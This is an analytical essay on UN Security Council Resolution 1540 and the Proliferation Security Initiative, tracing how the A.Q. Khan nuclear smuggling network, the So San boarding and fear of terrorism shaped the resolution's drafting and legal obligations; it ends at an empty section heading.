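# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative: responses to private nuclear networks

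## What did the Khan network do, and which gaps in the rules did it use?

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative are two international measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw and control the spread of these weapons by non-state actors, meaning people or entities that act without the lawful authority of any state. The Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003, is a voluntary arrangement in which governments help one another stop suspect shipments. Both began in the months around the exposure of a trading network, centred on the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, that had sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

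Khan, a metallurgist by training, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s on documents for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium lightly to fuel power stations or further to make bombs. According to *Shopping for Bombs*, by the BBC journalist Gordon Corera (2006), Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help after India defeated the country in 1971, and the government told him to go back to his job and collect what he could. He copied designs and learned which company made which part. Back in Pakistan, he ran an enrichment laboratory and bought from those companies. If a businessman asked $1,000 for a part, Khan's buyers might offer $1,500. "They literally begged us to buy their equipment," he wrote in 2001, in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association.

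In the second half of the 1980s the network began to sell as well as buy. Its first customer was Iran, whose officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Khan did not attend, and Corera puts his share at less than a quarter; European businessmen seem to have driven the deal. A larger sale of machines and parts began in about 1993. North Korea appears to have bartered missile technology for centrifuge technology during the 1990s. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later admitted to shipments of up to 20 centrifuges between 1997 and 2002. The German political scientist Monika Heupel, in *Das A.Q.-Khan-Netzwerk* (2008), thinks the true volume was probably far larger.

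Libya had almost no nuclear expertise of its own and tried to buy everything it needed from the Khan network. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, describes the dealings. A Libyan official met Khan in January 1984 and turned him down. Libya bought some drawings and components in 1991 and came back in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, then raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment and a workshop for making parts in Libya. Around the end of 2001 the network gave Libya documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA traced the goods for Libya to suppliers in 13 countries.

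In *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article for the London defence institute RUSI, Daniel Salisbury calls the network a hybrid of state and private proliferation. Iran and North Korea received mostly second-hand centrifuges and designs from Pakistan's programme. For Libya, the network relied far more on private industry, with workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa making goods to order.

How far the Pakistani state took part is still unclear. Its leaders denied any knowledge of the deals. Heupel finds that hard to believe, but she judges each deal separately. She thinks Pakistani decision-makers probably approved the early, limited dealings with Iran, and that the North Korean transfers could hardly have happened without at least the military's consent, but she sees little to suggest that anyone in government authorised the sales to Libya. Corera leans towards the view that Khan acted alone,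 with much the same exception for North Korea. If they are right, only the Libyan sales clearly fit the term "non-state actor" that Resolution 1540 would later use.

Accounts of who was in charge differ too. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, President George W. Bush (2004) described something like a firm, with Khan as director and a deputy who handled money and shipping. That deputy, the Dubai businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, told Malaysian police that the network was loose and had no head. He had a motive to say so, but Heupel also describes a flat structure of about 50 people who worked largely independently and often had other clients.

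### The rules as they stood

Governments control sensitive trade mainly through export licences, which give official permission to send an item to a buyer abroad. A control list names the items that need a licence. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A part that suits a centrifuge may also suit an oil rig or a water-treatment plant, so a ban would hurt a lot of legitimate trade, and officials have to assess the buyer as well as the item.

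The international rules behind these national systems were weak. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) obliges its members to supply certain nuclear goods only to countries that have inspection agreements with the IAEA. Exporting states had also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common control lists, including one for dual-use items. But membership in the Group was voluntary, and before 2004, as Heupel points out, a state was free to have no export controls at all. The lists also lagged behind the trade, because when the Group listed an item, traffickers often asked for its smaller, unlisted components instead.

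All of these rules were addressed to governments. The NPT bound Malaysia, but a Malaysian factory or a trader in Dubai had to comply only if national law required it.

### One shipment, from Malaysia to Taranto

In 2001 Tahir proposed that Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff, make parts that he said were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE shipped the order, worth about 13 million ringgit, in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Tahir had placed a consultant, Urs Tinner, at the factory. Tinner took back the drawings for each part once the staff had finished it and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told the staff that he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. Most of what is public about the factory comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004).

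No Malaysian export law covered the parts, and the country's atomic energy act had no provision for them. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers and more information about nuclear trade, and it did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SCOPE therefore needed no nuclear export licence, and no licensing officer had reason to ask who the final customer was. An inspection might not have helped much either, because when police later showed Malaysian nuclear specialists photographs of the parts, the specialists could not confirm that they were for a centrifuge.

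The police account needs some caution because it relies heavily on Tahir's statements and clears both SCOPE and Malaysia. The broadcaster VOA reported at the time that the prime minister's son was the major shareholder in SCOPE's parent group. The police also claimed that the NPT has no control over nuclear equipment, which is too sweeping given the treaty's rule on supply. But Heupel supports their main point, counting Malaysia's absence from the suppliers' group among the reasons the network went there.

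Police found SCOPE's delivery notes to companies in Dubai but nothing that showed an export to Libya. On one occasion Tinner had goods addressed to one Dubai firm delivered to another. The port suited the network because it had enormous traffic and lax import and export controls. The New York Times' *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (2004), an opinion article, called Dubai the traffickers' main hub for the previous two decades. Salisbury also points to the network's use of free zones, areas where traders can land, store, repack and re-export goods with few of the usual customs checks. A cargo could leave such a zone as a new consignment, with a different sender and new papers. The network often added forged end-user certificates, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what.

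The network also used Dubai for transshipment, the transfer of cargo between vessels in a third country on the way to its destination. According to a New York Times investigation excerpted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the network relabelled the containers there as "used machinery" and moved them to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The ship's manifest listed used machine parts, so a customs officer who had only that document would have had no obvious reason to open the containers.

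The network's middlemen were about as hard to regulate as its goods. Tahir, a Sri Lankan citizen with permanent residence in Malaysia, worked from Dubai to arrange the sale of Malaysian parts to Libya on behalf of a Pakistani. Other middlemen on the police's list included a German living in Switzerland and a Briton living in France with business in Dubai. Arranging a transfer between other parties, often in countries other than one's own, is called brokering. A law that applies only to goods leaving a state's territory does not cover a broker whose goods never enter that territory.

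After the network was exposed, states had few laws they could use against its members. Malaysia held Tahir under its Internal Security Act, which allowed the authorities to detain indefinitely anyone they judged a threat to national security. Heupel writes that Pakistan had no export control law under which to charge Khan, and its leaders did not want a trial in any case. Khan confessed publicly in February 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him and put him under house arrest. Courts in other countries convicted a few of his associates and gave most of them light sentences.

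The cargo was caught through intelligence work rather than a routine customs check. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and they followed the containers from Malaysia to Dubai and onto the BBC China. German authorities learned of the cargo, and the ship's Hamburg owner cooperated, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). After passing through the Suez Canal, the ship diverted to Taranto, in southern Italy. There, on 4 October 2003, US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers to unload, according to one account that Salisbury relays, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. Sources disagree about who made the seizure. Bush named German and Italian authorities, DW named American and British agents, and Heupel says the German navy intercepted the ship. US officials soon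 credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a claim that others have contested.

The operation was also incomplete. Even with agents inside the network, the authorities did not know about all the cargo bound for Libya. Another container of centrifuge parts stayed on board and arrived there in March 2004, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Mail & Guardian (2004). Tahir told police that a Turkish supplier's consignment for Libya was on the same ship and was not seized, and that he sent another load to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. He is the only source for these two claims, but the container that the IAEA described makes them easier to believe.

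### How much did the goods help the buyers?

Corera thinks Khan did lasting damage by making it easier for states to build a bomb. His best evidence is Iran, where IAEA inspectors first saw the Natanz enrichment site in February 2003 and found a programme far more advanced than anyone had suspected. A British inspector recognised the centrifuges as identical, to the millimetre, to models he remembered from Urenco nearly thirty years earlier. Salisbury counts at least ten models that Iran has since developed itself. In North Korea, an American scientist who visited a plant in 2010 saw what appeared to be about 2,000 centrifuges in operation.

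Libya's record looks very different. Libyan officials told the IAEA that the information they bought in 1991 was not worth what they had paid. They first tested a single centrifuge successfully in October 2000, more than three years after deliveries began, and by April 2002 they had not completed any of the linked groups of machines that enrichment requires. Libya received large numbers of parts for the advanced model, but essential ones never came, so its only complete machines of that type were two early samples. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) suggested that the suppliers had cheated Libya, that the missing components had gone back to the sender, or that somebody else had them.

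Salisbury lists several reasons for the poor result. The expertise needed to use the equipment was much harder to transfer than the equipment. The Libyan state lacked the capacity to absorb what it bought, and much of it was barely unpacked. Many of the network's goods were expensive and second-hand, and some were so bad that Khan had to send replacements. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, recalled telling the Libyans that Khan had charged them an estimated $100 million. They replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

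Libya is not an entirely fair test, however, because the advanced parts began to arrive in quantity only in December 2002, a year before Libya renounced the programme. The network had also built a large system in South Africa for running 1,000 centrifuges, but had not yet delivered it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the system would have greatly accelerated the Libyan effort.

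It is also hard to estimate how long Iran and North Korea would have taken without Khan, because both bought a great deal through their own illicit channels. Both had their own expertise and, in Heupel's view, went to Khan to skip stages of development. Some researchers whom Salisbury cites doubt that a determined state needs such a supplier at all. Together, the three cases suggest that the network probably saved time for buyers who already had capable engineers, and that it sold Libya a great deal that Libya could not yet use.

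The network's designs may outlast its hardware. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on nuclear weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Libya said it had done nothing with the weapon documents it received, and inspectors found no sign that it had. But individual members of the network also held weapons-related documents, some more up to date than a related document the IAEA had found in Iran.

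## Did exposure of the network produce the two responses?

Accounts of Resolution 1540 often name the Khan affair as one of its causes. According to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Security Council acted because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the revelation of Khan's black market in February 2004. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington research institute, gives the same two causes. However, Wuchte (2024), who coordinated US policy on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, describes it in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* as part of the response to the 2001 attacks and does not mention Khan.

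The dates settle part of the question.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2002 | G8 leaders, meeting at Kananaskis in Canada, agree principles for keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists |
| December 2002 | A Spanish warship boards the So San |
| 31 May 2003 | President Bush announces the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków |
| 4 September 2003 | Eleven governments publish the Initiative's principles |
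| 23 September 2003 | Bush asks the Security Council for a resolution |
| 4 October 2003 | Officials unload centrifuge parts from the BBC China at Taranto |
| October 2003 | The Council's permanent members begin to exchange drafts |
| 16 and 19 December 2003 | Two drafts call on states to "interdict" shipments |
| 4 February 2004 | Khan confesses publicly |
| 11 February 2004 | Bush describes the network in a speech and repeats his request |
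| 24 March 2004 | A new draft drops the word "interdict" |
| 22 April 2004 | The Council holds an open debate |
| 28 April 2004 | The Council adopts Resolution 1540 by 15 votes to none |

By the time Khan confessed, the Initiative was eight months old and the permanent members had been working on the resolution for about four months, so public exposure cannot have prompted either idea. But governments may have acted on what they already knew privately about the network, and the exposure may still have affected the resolution's content and how it passed.

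### The So San

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on a tip from American intelligence, stopped the So San on the high seas. The ship flew a North Korean flag and was bound for Yemen. Inspectors found 15 complete Scud-type missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel oxidiser hidden on board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), a briefing for the US Congress.

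On the high seas a ship is normally subject only to the authority of its flag state, the country in which it is registered. The Spanish could board because the North Korean registry listed no ship of that name. They could not keep the missiles, because no rule of international law stopped North Korea from selling them or Yemen from buying them, and Yemen claimed them as its property. The Spanish and American authorities let the ship go. Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy more from North Korea.

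Bush announced the Initiative less than six months later. The Congressional Research Service regards the boarding as a clear impetus for the Initiative, but doubts that the So San would have ended differently if it had already existed. That doubt seems right, since the Initiative relies on existing law, which was the problem in that case. The sale was also between two governments, whereas the Khan network relied on private workshops and middlemen.

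The boarding of the So San was probably not the whole cause. In the same month, the Bush administration published a national strategy against weapons of mass destruction that gave more prominence to interdiction, which means stopping or seizing shipments. Officials had presumably been working on the strategy for some time, so the interest in interdiction must have come before the boarding.

Impatience with formal diplomacy helps explain the Initiative's form. *Role of Resolution 1540 and Its Implications* (2007) quotes John Bolton, who ran arms control policy at the State Department when the Initiative began, as saying that a Council resolution or a treaty was "fine if you have unlimited time". The Initiative needed no ratification, only a commitment to shared principles, which the first eleven governments had ready by 4 September 2003. Bush still asked for a Council resolution on 23 September.

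### Why ask for a resolution in September 2003?

In *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, Bush (2003) warned of a "deadly combination" of outlaw regimes, terrorist networks and weapons of mass murder. He wanted a resolution that would call on every state to criminalize proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on its territory. He mentioned neither Khan nor Pakistan.

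Much of Resolution 1540 came out of counter-terrorism. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the Council had adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to act against terrorism and set up a committee to monitor their progress. The G8 principles of June 2002 were also about terrorists, and parts of Resolution 1540 repeat them almost word for word. Both texts, for example, call for "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure" dangerous items. The G8 leaders had also listed border checks and controls on exports, transshipment and brokering. They published these measures more than a year before the BBC China reached Taranto, so the measures were not a response to the exposure of the Khan network.

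Britain had been considering similar ideas. Datan (2005) reports in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a detailed history of the drafting, that early in 2003 the British government circulated a paper within the European Union that drew lessons from the counter-terrorism committee. This led to the idea of a Counter-Proliferation Committee, which other EU members generally liked. In September 2003 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained to the General Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years.

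The obvious alternative to a Council resolution was a treaty, but negotiations were going badly. Talks on a convention against nuclear terrorism had been stuck in a General Assembly committee since before September 2001. Efforts to start talks on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, had been stalled for years. Datan thinks that this deadlock won over even some states that disliked the Council acting as a legislature. In the open debate of April 2004, Chile's ambassador complained of an "obstructionist use of the rule of consensus" in treaty talks, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). USINFO's *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an American summary of the US ambassador's speech that day, called the resolution the quickest way to deal with the threat. But the talks had been stuck for a long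 time without anyone proposing a resolution like this one, so the deadlock explains why governments went to the Council but not why they did so in 2003.

The influence of secret knowledge about the Khan network is much harder to assess. The United States and Britain had agents inside the network before the seizure, and Washington apparently began giving Pakistan information about Khan's activities in August 2003, the month of SCOPE's last shipment from Malaysia. If Bush knew about SCOPE, he had a strong reason to want export controls in every country, but he also had a reason to leave Khan out of the speech, because the seizure at Taranto was still eleven days away. His silence about Khan is therefore weak evidence that the network didn't influence the speech.

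*UNSC Resolution 1540*, a US official account from 2004 carried by the news site Scoop, gives some support to the idea that exposure produced the responses. It describes concern about terrorism, a "growing awareness" of the Khan network, and companies that made specialised components for export without their governments' knowledge. Those companies sound very much like the Malaysian firm SCOPE. But officials wrote the account after the exposure, when Khan had become the natural example to use, and it does not make clear when the awareness began. The G8 principles weaken the case a little further, since a drafter could have copied their list of controls without knowing anything about Malaysia. Many of the government papers that might settle the matter are still classified.

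### What happened to the drafts

The first texts circulated among the five permanent members in October 2003. They seem to have been British and Russian, because the Americans were still writing theirs. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the US government took almost three months to produce its own proposal, another three to persuade the other permanent members and a final month to persuade the rest of the Council. Datan writes that a new draft appeared every three or four days at the busiest times.

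The negotiators made some of the most important changes between the drafts of 16 and 19 December. They added a reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the source of the Council's enforcement powers, to two paragraphs on national laws and controls. They also required states to enforce their controls as well as adopt them. By January the reference covered all the operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council wants done.

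Another change that week extended the controls on weapons-related materials to "equipment and technology". Datan attributes this to the difficulty of defining weapons-related goods and does not connect it with the seizure of the BBC China's cargo about two months earlier. Given the timing, the Khan case might have influenced the change.

The December drafts also called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation. This wording was close to the Initiative's and would have given it some backing from the Council. China, which was wary of the Initiative, objected. Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, had said that stopping ships at sea in this way violated international law. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Approves Resolution to Curb Spread of Illicit Arms* reported that China had threatened a veto. The word "interdict" remained in the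 January and February drafts, but the draft of 24 March asked states instead to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after this change. Wang told the open debate that the negotiators had deleted the reference to interdiction at his delegation's request.

The timing suggests that the exposure of Khan's network did not drive the negotiations. Bush had cited the BBC China as an example of what interdiction could do six weeks before the reference to interdiction disappeared from the draft resolution. If the exposure had given the Americans much extra leverage over China, it should have helped them keep that reference.

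After the vote on Resolution 1540, the US representative, James Cunningham, urged states to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and to join the Proliferation Security Initiative, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). Russia, another sponsor of the resolution, did not mention the Initiative in its statement.

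The text changed again after the permanent members showed it to other governments, by which time campaign groups had also obtained copies. The preamble gained two references to disarmament. A call to "counter" the threat of proliferation became a call to "address" it, which sounded less military. The March draft also introduced a committee to receive states' reports, initially for up to six months and in the final version for two years. The United States had resisted a committee and accepted it only about two weeks before adoption, although the British had been interested in one since early 2003.

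### What the exposure changed

The exposure most clearly affected the American argument. In his speech of 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's confession, Bush described the network at length and asked the Council to pass his resolution quickly. He also proposed that the Initiative pursue the networks themselves as well as shipments, including their laboratories, middlemen and money. The exposure gave him a reason to widen the Initiative's aims, though it could not have produced the Initiative itself. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the revelations also "added urgency" to the resolution.

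In the Council chamber, speakers put much more emphasis on terrorism. Britain's representative told the open debate that Osama bin Laden had called it a duty to obtain nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations press release *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, the United States also began its case with Al Qaeda. Spain's ambassador said that the resolution's context was "none other than the global fight against terrorism". Some speakers came closer to mentioning Khan. France referred to "the latest proliferation crises" and to dangerous technologies that traffickers were selling, and on the day of the vote Russia spoke of a "black market".

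Nobody who spoke after the vote on 28 April named Khan. This may have been partly out of tact, because Pakistan was an elected member of the Council that year, with a vote but no veto. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, voted for the resolution, although he had said in the open debate six days earlier that the threat from non-state actors was not imminent and that the Council was not the right body to oversee non-proliferation, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

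Akram's explanation was that the sponsors had revised the draft three times and had met Pakistan's main concerns. They had limited the appeals about treaties to states that had joined them, which mattered to Pakistan as a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. They had also added "henceforth" to the preamble, which Akram welcomed because it made clear that the resolution was not retroactive. According to Arms Control Today, Pakistan's obvious motive was to protect itself from punishment or pressure over the Khan affair. Of all the changes to the text, "henceforth" is the one that most plausibly resulted from the network's exposure, and it kept the network's past dealings outside the resolution's scope.

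Pakistan also affected the timetable, because it was due to take over the Council's presidency in May and US officials wanted a vote before then. Embarrassment over Khan may have made it harder for Pakistan to hold out, although Akram gave no sign of it. He told the Council that Pakistan would refuse any inspection of its nuclear facilities and go on developing its weapons.

### How much did each cause matter?

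Khan's public exposure did not cause the launch of the Initiative. The So San incident and existing American interest in interdiction explain the launch well enough. Private knowledge of the network could have added to that interest, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Fear of terrorism is the best-supported cause of the resolution. It appears in Resolution 1373, the G8 principles, Bush's request and most of the speeches in April 2004. Secret knowledge of the network probably strengthened the American and British wish for export controls everywhere, but this is an inference from timing and from one account officials wrote afterwards. The confession in February 2004 very likely helped the sponsors to finish by the end of April. But the permanent members had already put most of the main obligations into the December drafts, so without the confession the Council would probably still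 have adopted a similar resolution, perhaps some months later and without the word "henceforth".

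## What does Resolution 1540 require of every state?

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) has a preamble, twelve numbered operative paragraphs and a footnote with three definitions. Its legal force depends largely on the verbs. Paragraphs 1 to 5 begin with "decides", and they bind every member of the United Nations. Where the Council "calls upon" or "invites" states to do something, it is only recommending. (Paragraph 12 also begins with "decides", but it merely keeps the subject on the Council's agenda.)

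Resolution 1540 is binding because UN member states agree, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter sets out what the Council may do about a threat to peace. The Council must first find that such a threat exists (Article 39). It can then order measures that do not involve armed force, such as economic sanctions (Article 41), or military action (Article 42). To meet the Article 39 requirement, the resolution's preamble opens by calling the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "a threat to international peace and security". According to Spain, one of the sponsors, the Council invoked Chapter VII to put the resolution's binding character beyond doubt and to send a strong political message.

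### The binding paragraphs

Paragraph 1 bars governments themselves from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, make, obtain, hold, move, pass on or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, Ahlström interprets this as covering money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons. The NPT already barred its nuclear-armed members from transferring a nuclear weapon to any recipient. Paragraph 1 covers many more kinds of help, and it also binds Pakistan, India and Israel, which never joined the NPT.

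Under paragraph 2, states must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from doing the same things, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The words "in particular" mean that an anti-terrorism law alone is not enough, because the prohibition must also apply to a trader who wants only money. Ahlström notes that the word "laws" would involve the legislature in most countries. In the open debate of April 2004, some governments objected that their parliaments would have an international duty to pass laws without the say they normally have over a treaty.

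Neither paragraph mentions related materials, the resolution's term for the equipment, materials and technology that go into weapons. This matters for the Khan network, which mostly sold centrifuges, parts and drawings, and sold them to governments. On a close reading, paragraph 2 makes it a crime for a private group to build a nuclear weapon, or for anyone to help that group, but does not clearly cover a trader who helps a government build one. A prosecutor might argue for a wider reading, but most of what the network did would come under paragraph 3.

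Paragraph 3, the longest and most demanding part of the resolution, requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. The table pairs these duties with the Khan network dealings they would most plausibly have affected.

| Paragraph | What every state must have | Relevant dealings of the Khan network |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Measures to account for items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport | Second-hand centrifuges and designs that left Pakistan's own programme |
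| 3(b) | Physical protection | The same centrifuges and designs |
| 3(c) | Border controls and law enforcement against illicit trafficking and brokering | Tahir's work in Dubai as a go-between for Malaysian parts and a Libyan buyer |
| 3(d) | Controls on export, transit, transshipment and re-export, on related finance and transport, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties | SCOPE's unlicensed exports, the relabelled containers in Dubai and the forged end-user certificates |

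Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing paper for the London institute Chatham House, stress that a state must have these controls whether the other party is a government, a company or a terrorist group. A sale to the Libyan government would therefore come within paragraph 3. They think this takes the resolution beyond preventing terrorism and into non-proliferation more generally.

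Some of the duties are loosely worded. Paragraph 3(c) requires states to act against brokering "in accordance with their national legal authorities and legislation", so a government could argue that its law stops at its borders and that it need not pursue a resident who arranges sales between two other countries. Paragraph 3(d) is firmer because it lists the kinds of control a state must have. But its duties on finance and transport concern services "that would contribute to proliferation", and a bank that handles a payment for "used machinery" may not know that the sale contributes to proliferation.

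The duties are the same for a country with no nuclear, chemical or biological industry. Some governments seem to have thought otherwise, and the 1540 Committee, which the Council created to monitor the resolution's implementation, later told them that the duties were direct and binding. If only states with such industries had controls, traffickers could send their goods through the others, as the Khan network did through Dubai.

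Under paragraph 5, the resolution does not override any part of the NPT or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, or change the responsibilities of the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Without this paragraph, the Council's decision could have overridden parts of those treaties, because Article 103 of the Charter normally gives obligations to the United Nations priority over those under any other agreement.

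### A committee to receive reports

Paragraph 4 created the 1540 Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, for no more than two years. The committee was to report to the Council on implementation, using outside expertise where appropriate. States were to send it a first report within six months, by 28 October 2004, on steps they had taken "or intend to take", so a government could meet the deadline with a list of plans. The paragraph begins with "decides" but only "calls upon" states to report, so it is unclear whether the deadline was binding.

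Governments disagreed about what the Committee would do with the reports. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, Pakistan said in the open debate that the Committee would "merely collate and submit" them, Russia expected it to analyse them as well, and Britain wanted it to identify good practice and find out where countries needed technical help. Spain hoped that it would work like the Council's existing Counter-Terrorism Committee and have its own team of experts. The resolution does not settle this, since a duty to "report" could fit any of these roles.

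The Committee works by consensus, so any one of its members can block a decision. France called this the "best guarantee" that the Committee would treat states dispassionately, but consensus also makes it hard for the Committee to criticise any state that a Council member wants to protect. Germany hoped that after two years both the Committee and the resolution would have "fulfilled their task", but the Council has since extended the Committee's mandate several times.

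### What the Council only recommended

The remaining paragraphs are voluntary, though some cover measures that the binding duties seem to need. Paragraph 6 calls on states to develop national control lists "when necessary". Without a list, an export control system is difficult to run because exporters and customs officers can't easily tell which goods need a licence. Paragraph 7 invites states to help those that lack the laws, experience or money to comply, but no state has to provide help, and a state that needs it must ask. Ahlström thinks many developing countries could see the requirements of paragraph 3 as "totally unrealistic" because they lack resources.

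In paragraph 8, the Council calls on states to strengthen the treaties they have joined, adopt the national rules those treaties require, work with bodies such as the IAEA, and inform industry and the public of their obligations. Informing industry would have mattered at SCOPE, whose staff believed they were making oil and gas parts. In paragraph 9, the Council asks for dialogue on non-proliferation.

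In paragraph 10, the Council asks states to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", within their own laws and international law. Earlier drafts referred to interdiction, but the Council dropped the reference. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that the paragraph does not authorize stopping a ship by force, because it is not a decision and it requires compliance with existing law. A navy needs another legal basis to board a foreign ship on the high seas.

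Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought the division between the two kinds of paragraph was important. According to the UN Security Council's record of the vote, the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request. Akram took this as reassurance that the resolution would not "impose non-proliferation obligations on States", which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3. Britain's representative told the same meeting that the binding parts were "exactly that: a binding obligation on all States".

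### Three definitions and an undefined standard

Definitions are unusual in Security Council decisions, and these caused difficulty in the negotiations. They apply only to this resolution.

The resolution defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Earlier drafts covered systems merely intended for that use. The narrower wording excludes ordinary trade in drones and rockets, but also trucks and piloted aircraft. Pakistan asked who would judge whether a missile had been designed for this purpose, but the resolution does not give anyone that role.

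"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could serve to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. The Council did not say which arrangements were relevant or whose national lists counted. The lists of groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group are the obvious candidates. But Pakistan, which did not belong to that group, insisted that such lists "cannot automatically be accepted by or imposed upon" non-members.

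This dispute would have affected Malaysia, which in 2003 was outside the Group and had no export law for SCOPE's parts. If the Group's lists set the standard for every state, Malaysia would have had to control any part on them. If they set it only for members, Malaysia could have said that the parts were not related materials unless a treaty covered them. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition has no membership condition and because a state could otherwise avoid most of paragraph 3 by staying out of treaties and groups and having no control list of its own. But the Council did not say this explicitly, and in paragraph 6 it made control lists optional.

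An unlisted item is even harder to fit within the definition. The resolution does not mention catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows they are intended for use in weapons. Such controls may be part of an effective system, and paragraph 3 is broad enough to allow for them.

The definition includes technology, so it can apply to drawings and data as well as machines. However, the resolution does not specifically address technology sent across borders electronically. The Council did so later in recommendations, urging states in Resolution 1887 of 2009 to "control access to intangible transfers of technology" and repeating the point in the preamble to another resolution in 2011.

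Paragraphs 2 and 3 repeatedly use the words "appropriate" and "effective" together. Ahlström points out that the Council gave no criteria for either word and published no drafting records, which often help lawyers interpret an unclear treaty. In practice, each government decides whether its own measures are good enough. Still, a state with no law on nuclear exports is plainly in breach. A breach is much harder to show when a state has a law and a customs service but inspects very few containers, which was closer to the problem in Dubai.

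### Was Khan a non-state actor?

The third definition is of a non-state actor, an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The preamble mentions Al-Qaeda and other terrorists only as examples. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say the definition is wide enough to include ordinary companies, such as one that transports chemical weapons without the necessary permission. Ahlström adds that motive is irrelevant and cites the Khan network as an example of people who acted for money.

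The definition clearly covers Tahir and the other private middlemen. Khan is a harder case because he ran a Pakistani state laboratory. But the definition depends on whether a person has authority for the activity in question, so an official who sells his laboratory's centrifuges without permission is a non-state actor in that sale. If Khan sold to Libya without authorisation, as Heupel and Corera believe, the definition covers him for that deal.

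If the state approved a sale, the prohibitions on non-state actors probably would not apply to the scientist who carried it out, because he would be acting under his government's authority. Paragraph 1 would not clearly apply to his government either, since the buyers were states. If Pakistan's military consented to the North Korean transfers, as Heupel believes, similar transfers after 2004 might have fallen outside both paragraphs.

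Much then depends on the word "lawful", which the Council did not define. It might refer to national law, in which case informal approval from a general with no power to permit exports would not protect the seller. That reading is hard to apply to Khan, because Heupel found that Pakistan had no export control law under which to charge him, and it is unclear what lawful permission would have looked like. The word might also refer to international law, but Pakistan had not joined the NPT and so would not have broken that treaty by approving a sale.

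The words "any State" create another difficulty, because a broker could claim to act under the authority of the government that was buying. Tahir might have said that Libya had commissioned him. The best reply is probably that Libya, as a member of the NPT, had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and so could not lawfully authorise anyone to acquire them for it. That reply would not work for a buying state outside the treaty.

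Paragraph 3 still applies when the seller is a government, even where the other requirements do not, because its controls do not depend on who the seller is. A government that secretly approves a sale of centrifuges can hardly claim to have effective measures against proliferation. But the same government runs those measures, and the resolution gives nobody else the power to check them. According to a United Nations summary, one speaker in the open debate similarly complained that the draft ignored the threat from proliferation by states.

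### What did "henceforth" protect?

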